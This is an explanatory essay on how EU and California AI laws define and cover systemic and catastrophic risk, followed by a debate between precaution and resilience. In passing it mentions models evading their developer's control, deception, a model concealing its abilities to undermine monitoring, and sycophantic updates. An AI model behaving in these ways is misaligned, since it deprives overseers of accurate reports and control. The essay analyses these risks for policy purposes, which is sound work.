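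### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

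A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use what they learn from monitoring, incidents and near misses to list other risks that their model could pose to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and decide which of these are systemic. This second requirement covers much of what the developers' own frameworks lacked, though a company can meet it and still conclude that none of the other risks is systemic. The Code also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm.

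Hacker and colleagues object to the focus on the most advanced models. They also warn that the Act's computing threshold may miss small systems that important services depend on, while capturing large models that few institutions use. The Act regulates hiring software separately, as a high-risk use, but those rules apply to one system at a time and would not reveal that ten employers had rejected the same people.

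The Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law, uses reach to decide which services must manage systemic risk. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce four kinds: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. They must do so every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it can cover a harmful feed even if the feed runs on a simple model. But critics they cite complain that the law never defines systemic risk, and that experts from different fields can assess the same platform in incompatible ways. Hacker and colleagues also find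 that neither law deals properly with harm from several AI systems interacting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

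The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many separate events, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that made 12,000 people's mental health worse in a week. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This duty mainly covers injuries, deaths and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, so most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September would probably not qualify.

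| Law | Individual harm | Group harm | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Mainly through reports of serious incidents | Only if tied to the most advanced models | Only if tied to the most advanced models |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content, harm to minors and well-being | Discrimination on very large platforms | Public debate and elections, but not competition in hiring or prices |
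| SB 53 | Only as part of a catastrophe, or in a critical safety incident | Not covered | Only sudden disasters above the threshold |

None of the three would have required anyone to measure how a shared hiring model affects a labour market. The US has no equivalent federal law, and IAPP wrote in September 2026 that the chance of Congress passing one before the November election might be remote.

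### Precaution or resilience

These methods serve two strategies. Precaution means holding a system back until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. Resilience means accepting that some failures will happen and preparing society to notice them early, limit the damage and recover.

The best-known case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects depended on how quickly people and organisations changed their habits. They expect people and organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base strict policies on it, and prefer measures that would help whether or not the danger is real.

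Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger defences at the places where attacks arrive, because the context needed to recognise an attack is often available only there. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the message went to 100,000 strangers with a suspicious link. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The evidence on shared hiring models gives some support to the concern about single points of failure.

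Precaution can cause harm that is easy to overlook, because its victims are as hard to identify as those of societal harm. If a medical tool would prevent 100 deaths a month, delaying it by three months means 300 more people die.

The main reply is that people cannot always respond in time. If harm grows at a steady rate, its size when the response takes effect is

initial harm × 2^(response time / doubling time)

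If a response takes eight weeks, harm that doubles every six months grows by about a quarter in that time, while harm that doubles every week becomes 256 times as large. Slow adoption by businesses offers little protection against the faster-growing harm, because an attack by AI agents does not depend on how quickly a hospital or bank reorganises its work. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the July attack, according to The Decoder.

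Other harm cannot be undone. Stelling and colleagues note that aviation became safer by learning from accidents, which only works if people survive the first accident and can correct its cause. They add that a model may conceal its abilities, which would undermine the monitoring that resilience relies on. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning shot that might be the last. This is a personal judgement, and the attack can also support the case for learning from accidents, since the damage was limited and the public learned a good deal from the inquiry.

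Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, as do most supporters of precaution. The two sides disagree mainly about when to block a release. Blocking makes most sense where harm would spread faster than people could respond, or where nobody could reverse the release, as with published weights. For an update that makes a model sycophantic, a staged release and good monitoring are usually better than a long delay, though they don't help a user who has already been badly hurt.

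Neither precaution nor resilience works well against slow damage to society. A developer cannot test before release what will happen when half of all job applicants or scientists use its product, so precaution would mean banning the product based on a guess. Resilience depends on somebody noticing the damage while people can still reverse it, but no company currently has to look for it and few researchers have the data.
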